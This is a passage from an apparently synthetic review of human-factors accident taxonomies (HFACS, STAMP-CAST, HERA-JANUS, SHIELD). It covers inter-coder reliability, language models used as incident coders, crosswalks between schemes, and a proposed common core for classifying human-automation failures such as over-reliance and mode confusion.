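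In his reply to Burnham, Shappell argued that nanocodes are not part of HFACS. Organisations write their own, and he thought the Defense Department should have cut its list before giving up on the framework. He blamed low agreement in some studies on poor training, small numbers of accidents and coders having to find the causes before classifying them. He cited the test with 125 professionals as evidence that trained coders can reach acceptable agreement.

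Burnham is right that overall percentage agreement is poor evidence when most codes obviously do not apply, and Shappell is right that the failure of 147 nanocodes does not show that the 19 broad categories fail too. But Shappell's defence is less useful to someone studying automation, because the main categories have no separate place for over-reliance or mode confusion. An organisation that wanted to count these would have to add something like a nanocode, and HFACS coders have agreed least on detailed codes.

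### Methods that record how causes are connected

HFACS coders can give an accident two labels but cannot record that one cause led to the other. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compared three methods that do record this. AcciMap places each contributing factor at a level of the system, from equipment up to government, and draws links between factors. AcciNet attaches the factors to a network of tasks. STAMP-CAST, based on Leveson's work, assigns each factor to a control or feedback loop and classifies what went wrong there.

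Thirty researchers and safety practitioners learned all three methods, practised on the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and then analysed the Uber crash in Tempe. They repeated the exercise four weeks later. Few had much previous experience with the methods. The participants were given the contributing factors, so they could disagree only about where the factors belonged and how they were connected.

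The researchers measured agreement between people by comparing ten of the participants with one another. Their main figure was the hit rate, the share of one analyst's choices that another analyst also made, and they considered anything above 0.80 acceptable. The median was 0.57 for STAMP-CAST and 0.42 for both AcciMap and AcciNet. The false alarm rate, the share of options one analyst left out that another chose, was low for every method, at about 0.11 or less. This is only weak evidence of agreement because the analysts, like the Air Force coders, had many options that both could easily leave out.

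Links between factors were the hardest part. With AcciMap, the median hit rate was 0.57 for placing factors at a level and 0.27 for drawing links. HFACS loses links such as "the design of the emergency braking led the company to depend on the operator". AcciMap records them, but two analysts would often draw different links from the same facts.

STAMP-CAST did best, and the researchers recommend it to practitioners who work alone or in small teams. Its lead may come partly from how the exercise was set up. With STAMP-CAST, the analysts had 17 factors to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap, and they classified failures from a list instead of drawing links freely.

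The participants were not very consistent with themselves either. When they repeated the analysis four weeks later with the same list of factors, their average hit rate against their own first analysis was between 0.54 and 0.56 for all three methods. Differences in profession or opinion cannot explain this, so the methods probably leave too much undecided.

### Agreement on AI incidents

Coders of AI incidents have reported higher agreement than this, but usually on easier or more controlled tasks. In Wang and colleagues' study of 12 failure modes, for instance, the kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 came from two people who had written the definitions together. Popchanovska and colleagues' two coders reached a pooled kappa of 0.76 over all 32 categories of response, but they gave exactly the same set of labels to only 81 of the 300 records (27%).

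In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children, and two coders independently labelled 150 of them. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm. Kappa was 0.58 for whether an incident could plausibly have caused harm that the reports did not confirm. Alpha for the failure mode was 0.67, at the bottom of the range for tentative conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

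One of their worked cases shows why failure modes are harder to agree on. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The harm is fairly clear. The researchers coded the failure as poor reliability of the AI system and noted that nobody had confirmed the detection before the police responded. Someone studying over-reliance might treat the missing check as the main failure. Because coders could assign only one failure mode to each incident, these two would record different ones even if they agreed on the facts.

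The coders disagreed most about whether a system had violated the norms of its setting or broken rules on governance, and about whether a use was improper or malicious. The first distinction separates two of the largest groups in the study, norm violations (398 incidents) and governance failures (227), which together make up almost half the total. Reclassifying 86 norm violations as governance failures would make governance failures the larger group. This disagreement has less effect on the broader finding that most of the failures lay in how people deployed and used the systems, because both groups support it.

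### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of reports is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models assign the labels. The usual test is whether a model's labels match a person's about as well as two people's labels match each other. GPT-5-mini easily met this standard in Popchanovska and colleagues' study.

| Comparison | Pooled kappa | Identical sets of labels |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 0.76 | 27% |
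| Model and first person | 0.84 | 48% |
| Model and second person | 0.88 | 55% |

When a model agrees with each of two people more than they agree with each other, the reason may be that each person made occasional mistakes that neither the other person nor the model made. In that case, the model's labels would be better than either person's.

The model and the people saw only the names of the categories, without their definitions, so their agreement shows that they understood the names in much the same way, but not that they followed the taxonomy's rules. Those rules are not always easy to follow. One assigns fines from regulators to the legal category, but a worked example in the paper labels such a fine both legal and financial.

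All the coders also worked from a list of actions that the model had extracted from the news articles. Another model compared a sample of 375 extracted statements with the articles and judged 87% of the statements faithful. A mistake in the other 13% would reach every coder, so they could agree on a label for something the article did not say.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to find incidents that match a precise question. They compared its decisions on two questions with those of a human panel, and the model's decisions fell within the range of disagreement among the panelists. They describe this comparison as a sanity check with negligible statistical significance.

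One of their results shows why people still need to read the entries a model matches. The researchers used a model to estimate, from the AI Incident Database, how often AI chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm in conversations with US users who sought support. The estimate was two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one on OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and one on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The model may have been right to classify both as relevant, but the total combined population estimates with individual deaths.

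HFACS has been harder for models. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small language model to assign codes from the lowest two tiers to accidents involving private and other small aircraft. On 100 test accidents, it assigned at least one correct code in 88% of cases and the full correct set in 18%, up from 4% before training. Two larger general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, assigned the full correct set in 7% and 12% of cases. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

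Matching the full set of codes is a strict test, and Ahmadi and colleagues do not report how often two people would pass it. People in the incident-response study did so only 27% of the time, though with a different taxonomy. About half the codes the trained model assigned were wrong, which is a more informative figure. An airline using the model to count decision errors would need to know whether the wrong codes were spread evenly across categories or concentrated in a few.

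*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind the AI Incident Tracker. The tool is a proof of concept that uses Claude Sonnet to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database under the MIT taxonomies and rate the severity of each kind of harm. It rates severity in a separate step, using only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to mistakes. It also saves a short reason for each decision, so a person can see where a bad label came from.

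In spot-checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Differences were more common for harms that depend on wording than for countable harms. Mylius said that trends in the data should be treated as illustrative until a fuller study had checked the tool.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Coders can agree and still be wrong. In the Air Force study, the researchers also compared the pilots' labels with a set of standard answers. In the last training round, all three pilots chose the same label 72% of the time, but all three matched the standard answer only 67% of the time. In 5% of cases, therefore, they agreed on a label that differed from the standard answer. The standard answers could also be wrong, since they too depended on someone's judgment.

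Using one language model to classify accidents in every domain removes some kinds of disagreement. Mylius argues that recoding old records under one taxonomy would make incompatible datasets comparable. The argument has some merit, because a single model isn't tied to the traditions of aviation or the chemical industry, and it can recode every record whenever the definitions change.

However, a model will make the same kind of mistake in every domain. If it tends to attribute accidents to the person whenever a report mentions inattention, it will do so for pilots, drivers and plant operators. Two runs of the model would agree almost perfectly, and a second model with similar training might agree as well, so neither comparison would reveal the bias.

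A consistent bias does not cancel out when researchers compare two domains, because it depends on how the reports are written. The NTSB often discusses reliance on automation directly, whereas a coder has to infer it for Buncefield. A model that looks for explicit statements would find more over-reliance in the NTSB's reports, even if it were equally common in both sets of accidents. Popchanovska and colleagues found a similarly uneven error in the extraction step, where mistakes were concentrated in non-English articles.

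### How coder error creates a false difference

Two figures describe a coder's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder finds, and specificity is the share of other reports that the coder correctly leaves unmarked. Together with the true rate, they determine the rate that the coder will report:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that over-reliance contributed to 30% of the accidents in each of two domains, and specificity is 95% in both. Coders find 90% of the true cases in domain A, where the reports discuss automation in detail, and 60% in domain B, where the reports say less about it.

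| Out of 1,000 reports | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases of over-reliance | 300 | 300 |
| True cases that coders find | 270 | 180 |
| Other reports that coders wrongly mark | 35 | 35 |
| Total that coders report | 305 | 215 |
| Reported rate | 30.5% | 21.5% |

The two domains are identical, but the coders' errors produce a gap of nine percentage points between them. Domain A's figure is close to the truth partly by luck, because the 35 cases the coders wrongly included nearly offset the 30 they missed.

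Collecting more reports would make the problem worse. A careful reader would ignore a nine-point gap based on 30 reports from each domain, because it could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, the same gap is more than four times its standard error, so it would look like a well-established difference.

Wen and colleagues put over-reliance at 20% for plants and 30% for vehicles. That gap is about the same size, so a difference in how the CSB and the NTSB write their reports could account for all of it.

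Coder error can also hide a real difference. If over-reliance contributed to 46% of the accidents in domain B, coders who found only 60% of the cases would report about 30.5%, the same as in domain A. Errors can also inflate rare categories. If mode confusion occurred in 2% of accidents, coders with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would report 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the cases they reported would be false positives.

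If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity in each domain, they can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For domain B this gives (0.215 − 0.05) ÷ 0.55, which is 30%, the correct figure. The two accuracy figures are hard to find. To estimate them, researchers need a sample of accidents from each domain with better evidence than the ordinary report, such as cockpit recordings, control-room logs or interviews with the people involved. They can then check how often a coder who had only the report chose the category that the better evidence supports.

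Kappa cannot replace that check. If the coders in domain B missed cases at random, each would miss different ones, and their kappa would fall to about 0.38, low enough to reveal the problem. But if a report omits the fact that the operator had stopped checking the gauge, both coders and a language model will agree that the accident did not involve over-reliance, and that agreement will raise their kappa.

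## Combining and translating taxonomies between domains

Even careful, consistent coders cannot compare cockpit accidents with control-room accidents if each industry uses different categories. They need either one scheme for both industries or a way to translate between the existing schemes. Safety researchers have joined schemes at least twice, once across the Atlantic and once between aviation and shipping. Their experience is useful to anyone who wants to do the same for human–automation failure.

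### Which taxonomies travel

SAFEMODE, an EU-funded project on human factors in aviation and shipping, began by reviewing existing reporting systems. Save and colleagues compared 16 of them from aviation, shipping, railways, nuclear power and space operations. They included only systems that dealt at least partly with people's role in accidents and that an industry or official body had adopted, which excluded purely academic schemes. Half of the 16 came from aviation. Only three came from shipping, partly because information about its systems was hard to find.

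They placed each taxonomy on two axes. One runs from event-driven to model-based, and the other from domain-specific to general.

| | Event-driven | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Ten Incident Factors (railways), a borderline case | HFACS (aviation), HEIST (railways), SACADA (nuclear) |
| **Domain-specific** | ADREP, CAST/ICAO and six others | HERA (air traffic control), TRACEr (shipping version), NASA-HFACS (space) |

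The sixteenth, a tool for rating air traffic risks, fell between event-driven and model-based.

The table contains almost no event-driven lists that work across industries, because these lists are usually based on what happens in one industry. They include events such as undershoots or capsizings, which have no meaning in a refinery. A model-based list starts from noticing, deciding and acting, which pilots, ships' officers and plant operators all do.

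That generality makes coding harder and loses detail. Coders need a reasonable grasp of the underlying theory and more information about the event than many reports contain. When Save and colleagues rated five model-based schemes against eight requirements, HFACS scored high for being generic enough to interpret consistently, but low for explaining the mental process behind an error and for including an industry's own terms. HERA scored high on the last two but only medium on consistent interpretation. No scheme scored high on everything, and probably none could, since Save and colleagues concede that some of their requirements conflict.

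### HERA-JANUS: joining two air traffic schemes

Around 2000, the FAA was adapting HFACS to air traffic control while Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was developing HERA. *Development of an FAA-EUROCONTROL Technique for the Analysis of Human Error* (Pounds and Isaac, 2002) describes how the two organisations combined HFACS and HERA.

One test incident shows how the schemes differ. A pilot repeated an altitude instruction incorrectly, and the controller missed the mistake. In HFACS, the controller's error was a skill-based error, specifically a lapse of attention. In HERA, it was a failure to detect something heard, with "expectation bias" as the mechanism, meaning roughly that the controller heard what he expected to hear. HERA's classification is more useful for designing training, but HFACS prompts the coder to look at supervisors and managers, whom HERA covered in less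 detail.

The schemes also used different units of analysis. HFACS coders analysed each incident as a whole, working backwards from the final unsafe act. HERA coders worked forwards from the beginning and analysed every error separately, so one incident could produce several complete analyses. Comparing HERA totals with HFACS totals would therefore have meant comparing errors with incidents.

To find out what was worth keeping from HERA and HFACS, four air traffic specialists and three researchers used both schemes to code 20 incidents, half European and half American. They then spent three days agreeing on the coding of ten. A second group of specialists ranked the resulting terms by how much each helped them understand the incident. They generally preferred HERA's terms and ranked most HFACS terms about supervision and management low. Pounds and Isaac warn against giving these rankings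 too much weight, because the incident reports contained little about management. HERA also had an advantage because it was written for air traffic control.

The combined scheme, called JANUS or HERA-JANUS, puts HERA's detailed questions about mental processes inside HFACS's wider structure. Coders break an incident into a series of "critical points", at which someone's error changed the course of events, and analyse each point separately.

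Isaac, Lyons and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of the Human Error in ATM (HERA-JANUS) Technique*, report two European trials. In the first, in 2000, 27 people coded errors in reports. The organisers had marked the errors beforehand because they expected participants to pick out different ones otherwise, which would have made the results useless. Even with that help, kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 across the five levels tested. (Pounds and Isaac, citing a draft report on what appears to be the same trial, give 0.44 to 0.50 for one broad level.) Isaac and colleagues describe values of 0.40 or less as poor, yet they conclude that agreement was high, largely because the results were statistically significant, which here means only that the coders did better than chance.

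The second trial, in 2002, used seven participants who had each had five days' training and had already analysed at least seven incidents. They agreed 81% of the time on the type of error and 60% on the mental process behind it, and took an average of 80 minutes per incident. These results look much better than the first trial's, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from experience. Isaac and colleagues had revised the terms and flowcharts after the first trial, and this time they reported only percentages because they decided that kappa was unsuitable.

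*Validation of the JANUS Technique* (Pounds and Isaac, 2003) describes the American trial, which used interviews with 215 people about 79 air traffic errors, most of them at radar facilities. The FAA's existing form listed an average of 1.7 causes per incident. JANUS interviews with the controllers responsible produced 3.6 psychological factors per incident, and interviews with everyone involved produced 9.6 factors about the circumstances. JANUS may give a fuller account, or a longer list of questions may just produce more answers. Pounds and Isaac could not strictly test agreement because they had to work around live operations, and they accept that they could not fully claim validity without such a test.

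### SHIELD: one scheme for aviation and shipping

SAFEMODE later built its own taxonomy from HERA and NASA-HFACS, a more detailed version of HFACS for space operations. *SHIELD Human Factors Taxonomy and Database* (2023) describes this taxonomy, which has 113 factors in four layers.

| Layer | Categories | Factors | An example relevant to automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 5 | 19 | Missed or late visual detection |
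| Preconditions | 12 | 62 | Unsuitable mental model |
| Operational leadership | 3 | 15 | Inadequate risk assessment |
| Organisation | 4 | 17 | Unsuitable design of equipment or procedures |

These factors are the same for both industries. Some of the work of making them general was simple, such as planning to replace "controller" with "operator". Details specific to one industry, such as the type of event, the vehicle, the phase of the journey and the sea or runway conditions, go in separate fields. A runway incursion and a collision at sea can therefore have the same human factor but different event codes.

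SHIELD has categories that suit problems with automation better than those in HFACS. "Unsuitable mental model" lists a wrong understanding of automation as an example, so a coder can put mode confusion there, although the factor also covers every other kind of misunderstanding. Over-reliance fits under "confidence level", which covers misjudging oneself, a colleague or the equipment, and includes the example of a late response caused by over-reliance on a ship-tracking display.

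The project's partners coded 176 aviation events and 256 maritime ones. In both industries, the most common unsafe acts involved planning, decisions and communication, and the largest group of preconditions was poor awareness. Lack of experience, training and skill was considerably more prominent in the maritime events. Aviation crews more often failed to cross-check one another or speak up.

These differences may be real, but the two sets of reports were very unlike each other. Of the aviation events, 167 were incidents and nine were accidents, whereas 246 of the maritime events were accidents. An accident investigator can check a ship's officer's training records, but a pilot writing a short voluntary report about a bad approach is much less likely to mention poor training. The gap in competence could therefore come from the kind of report. The project offered its figures only to illustrate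 what SHIELD could do, and they don't support much more than that.

To evaluate SHIELD, the project sent questionnaires to 23 people in the two industries and got 18 back. Most average scores for the usefulness of features such as the search page and report forms were close to 4 out of 5. The evaluation did not measure whether independent coders would choose the same factors. In the original coding, a second partner reviewed each analysis and the two discussed it until they agreed. That probably caught mistakes, but there is no figure for how often their first choices differed. The paper also does not report whether an aviation specialist and a maritime specialist would code the same accident alike, which is the first thing to establish before comparing the two industries.

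Maritime organisations took up SHIELD anyway. The European Maritime Safety Agency used it to help classify contributing factors in a study that drew on 351 investigations, and CHIRP Maritime, a confidential reporting programme, adopted it for its analyses. CalMac, a ferry company, re-examined three incidents with SHIELD and found 54 factors, compared with 23 in its earlier HFACS-based analysis. As with JANUS, the increase is partly due to the taxonomy's longer list of factors. Aviation organisations were less keen, possibly because they already used several taxonomies.

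The most persuasive result came from within one industry. Two analysts coding incidents from a single air traffic centre noticed that "tempo of operations" kept recurring, even though the controllers' errors were different each time. They wondered whether the centre was handling too much traffic, which someone reading the incidents one at a time would have had little reason to ask.

### How a crosswalk works

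The SHIELD team went back to the original reports and coded them from scratch. This is the best way to get comparable labels, but it is slow, and impossible where the reports are confidential. A crosswalk, which converts existing labels from one taxonomy to another, takes less work.

The American JANUS trial included a simple crosswalk. An air traffic expert went through the FAA's form, judged 32 of its items to be causes, and matched each to a JANUS category. "Failure to detect displayed data", for instance, went under perception and vigilance. But 47% of the JANUS categories had no matching item on the form, so old records could be translated into JANUS only in broad terms, because the finer details had never been collected.

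To build one, a researcher starts with the definitions and examples in each taxonomy, since names can be misleading. The researcher then checks that the two categories refer to the same sort of thing, because an act and a harm cannot be equivalent even if their names are similar. The last step is to decide how the categories are related. In the table, "the five types" are the ones Wen and colleagues used to classify their sixty accidents, and "the agent modes" are the 12 from Wang and colleagues.

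| First category | Second category | The second is... | What to do with the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFACS: failure to correct a known problem | SHIELD: no correction of unsafe practices | Nearly the same | Convert in either direction |
| Five types: mode confusion | SHIELD: unsuitable mental model | Broader | Convert from first to second only |
| Five types: human error | SHIELD: sequence error | Narrower | Convert from second to first only |
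| Five types: over-reliance | Agent modes: unhealthy dependency | Overlapping | Recode the reports |
| Agent modes: boundary violation | Five types | Without a counterpart | Report separately |

Checking each match in both directions shows whether one category is broader than the other. HFACS's "routine violation" requires a habit that those in charge tolerate, while SHIELD's "routine workaround" requires only the habit. Every routine violation is therefore a routine workaround, but a pilot who regularly skips a check without his managers' knowledge belongs only in the SHIELD category.

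When an accident can have several labels, a researcher converting counts from one taxonomy to another has to count incidents rather than add up labels. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene and 42 in which an intervention failed. If another taxonomy had one category covering both, it could contain anywhere from 60 to 102 of these incidents, depending on how many carried both labels.

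Crosswalks also cannot always be chained together. If mode confusion falls inside "unsuitable mental model", and that falls inside a broader category, then mode confusion falls inside the broader category too. But two categories that each overlap a third may have no cases in common.

The last step is to test the crosswalk on a sample of reports. Coders label each report using both taxonomies, and the researcher checks whether translating the first set of labels with the crosswalk produces the second. The FAA's crosswalk relied on one expert's judgement, and a second expert might have matched some items differently.

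### One Tesla crash in four taxonomies

The fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 illustrates how much labels for the same accident can differ. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. He received seven visual and six audible warnings before the car drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. According to Wang and colleagues, he had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it.

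Wang and colleagues chose the last label in the table. The others are the most natural choices given these facts.

| Taxonomy | Labels |
|---|---|
| HFACS | Skill-based error; adverse mental state; technological environment |
| SHIELD | Missed visual detection, or no decision; inattention; confidence level; risk underestimation; technology creating an unsafe situation; unsuitable design |
| The five types | Over-reliance or passive monitoring |
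| The 12 agent modes | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency |

No label appears in more than one row, so someone looking for similar crashes would need a different search term for each database. The HFACS search for adverse mental states would also return every crash in which the pilot was stressed or distracted for an unrelated reason.

The agent mode is the only label that depends on the driver's history. If he had bought the car that morning and trusted it just as much, "dependency" would no longer fit, but the labels in the other three rows could stay the same.

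SHIELD requires a distinction that the facts may not support. It gives different codes to a driver who never saw the truck and a driver who saw it and did nothing, and its guidance allows a perception label only if there is evidence that the person failed to perceive something. This driver could not tell anyone whether he had seen the truck.

The manufacturer's design choices are also hard to classify. A coder can record Tesla's in SHIELD's organisation layer, although that layer was designed mostly for airlines and shipping companies. In HFACS, they fit only under the technological environment, where Boeing's were coded for Asiana 214, and the upper tiers stay empty for a private motorist, who has no supervisor or employer. Neither the 12 modes nor the five types include a label for design.

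With the five types, the coder has to choose between over-reliance and passive monitoring even when the driver plainly did both. Merging the two would remove this problem and, in the sixty accidents, give a clearer difference between plants and vehicles (11 cases against 20). But the merged figure wouldn't show how many drivers misjudged what their cars could do and how many understood but got bored. Drivers who misjudged their cars might need clearer limits on where the system will operate, while bored drivers might need a camera that detects when they look away.

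It makes more sense to store the labels separately and merge them only when reporting results, because splitting a merged category later means going back to the original reports.

### A small common core

A taxonomy of human–automation failure could separate shared factors from industry-specific fields, as SHIELD does, but with a much smaller shared part. Six questions would cover most of what the domains have in common.

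| Core category | Question for the coder | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Did the person trust the system beyond what it could do? | What the person relied on, whether it was wrong, and how they could have checked |
| Passive monitoring | Had someone who was meant to be supervising disengaged? | Hand or eye tracking, control-room logs |
| Mode confusion | Did the person believe the system was in a different state? | Displays, recordings, interviews |
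| Limited visibility | Was it hard to find out what the system was doing? | Screen layouts, activity logs |
| Failed or late intervention | Did the person lack the time or the means to stop the failure? | A timeline from first warning to harm |
| Disuse | Did the person ignore or switch off automation that would have helped? | Settings, alarm history |

The coder would answer each question "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and could answer "yes" to more than one, so the Tesla crash would count as both over-reliance and passive monitoring. "Cannot tell" has to be separate from "no" because a report that doesn't mention whether an operator was watching is not evidence that he was.

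Each domain would keep its own categories as extensions. Aviation could still record undershoots, and process plants could still record the weight of material leaked. AI databases could keep boundary violation and behavioural drift, which have no good equivalent in older automation. Every record would also include whether the system had learned its behaviour from data, so that researchers could separate AI from conventional automation.

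HFACS and several other schemes can list two labels without showing how they are connected. JANUS's critical points would help with this by putting events in order. At Buncefield, for example, one point would be the gauge freezing, and the next would be the staff continuing to wait for alarms that depended on it. An ordered list does not prove that one point caused another, but it records more of what happened than an unordered set of codes.

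Coders should also give the evidence for each answer. Coders using SHIELD are already asked to explain their choices, but quoting the relevant passage would be better. Save and colleagues observed that some taxonomies have changed the language of incident reports, because people adopt the form's terms. If a form had a box for over-reliance, investigators might use the word more freely, and coders would then agree more often without knowing any more about what happened. The form's wording is less likely to affect how investigators report a specific fact, such as hands being on the wheel for 25 seconds.

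### Testing the core on two industries

The obvious test is to have coders from each industry classify accidents from both. Suppose four process-safety specialists and four road-safety specialists each independently read 60 plant reports and 60 vehicle reports. These invented figures show how often each group might find over-reliance.

| | Plant reports | Vehicle reports |
|---|---|---|
| Process-safety coders | 20% | 35% |
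| Road-safety coders | 30% | 45% |

When both groups coded both sets of accidents, each found over-reliance to be 15 percentage points more common in vehicle accidents than in plant accidents. If each industry had coded only its own accidents, as usually happens, the published figures would have been 20% for plants and 45% for vehicles, a gap of 25 points. The extra ten points come from the road-safety coders, who were more likely to see over-reliance in accidents from either industry. If the two groups had found gaps of very different sizes, the category would not yet be suitable for comparing the industries.

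The organisers should mark the critical points in advance for half the reports and leave the coders to find them in the rest. In four responses to a later survey, users of HERA-JANUS complained that identifying the error was difficult, so a test that skips this step will make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is. It would also help to add some shipping accidents, which neither group knows well, and to decide before coding starts how much agreement is enough.

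Coding 120 reports would take each coder 160 hours, or about four working weeks, at the 80 minutes per incident that experienced HERA-JANUS users needed. Answering six questions should take less time than applying a scheme with more than 350 categories, but reading long accident reports would still be slow. The test also would not reveal cases that both groups missed because the reports left out the evidence.

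### The case for leaving taxonomies separate

According to Sidhu and colleagues, conflicting definitions of an AI incident cause problems because the definition determines what a company must report, but taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions.

This is a good argument against replacing every taxonomy with a single scheme. An engineer trying to prevent corrosion has no use for categories of misplaced trust. Even within air traffic control, the specialists who compared HERA with HFACS mostly wanted detail about the controller's thinking, which would not help a manager deciding how many controllers to employ.

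The argument is much weaker when two taxonomies are meant to answer the same question. The NTSB, Wen and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all have a category for people who leave too much to a machine, but they define it differently, with little benefit to anyone. Agreeing on shared definitions for these few categories would take little effort, and the specialised taxonomies could otherwise stay as they are.

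The core could still become a seventeenth scheme that nobody uses. Save and colleagues note that taxonomies have rarely been widely accepted, and aviation's lack of enthusiasm for SHIELD suggests that organisations are reluctant to replace the ones they already use. The core would therefore have to be short enough to add to existing records. Researchers could also start by coding published reports themselves, without waiting for regulators to change their forms. If coders from different industries could not agree in the test, it would be better to keep the taxonomies separate and stop comparing their totals.

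### When the definitions change

Any taxonomy that people use for long will need revising, and each revision can break a trend, as new categories have in aviation. While developing their categories, Wang and colleagues split "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the people involved could have done different things in each case. They also merged cases in which users did not know what an agent could access into "boundary violation". If they had been publishing annual figures at the time, these changes would have made one category appear to shrink and another to grow, with no change in how agents behaved.

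A small core should need revising less often, because most new kinds of event would go into the extensions. When a core definition has to change, the database's maintainers should give it a new version number, store that number with every label, and keep the old labels. Coders should then apply both versions to the same sample of reports.

Narrowing a definition can make a rise in cases look like a fall. Suppose one year has 60 recorded cases of over-reliance, a narrower definition takes effect at the end of that year, and the next year has 54 recorded cases, or 10% fewer. Coders apply both definitions to a sample and find that 40 of the 50 cases that meet the old definition also meet the new one. The first year's 60 cases are then equivalent to about 60 × 0.8 = 48 under the new definition, so cases rose from about 48 to 54.

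The conversion is uncertain because the sample is small. With 50 cases, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.69 and 0.91, which puts the earlier year's equivalent between 41 and 55, so the rate may not have changed. A larger sample would narrow the range. The ratio could also go out of date if the mix of accidents changed, for instance if the typical case became trusting an AI agent too much rather than a tank gauge. Somebody would then have to recode the old reports, which is possible only if the database has kept their full text as well as the labels.
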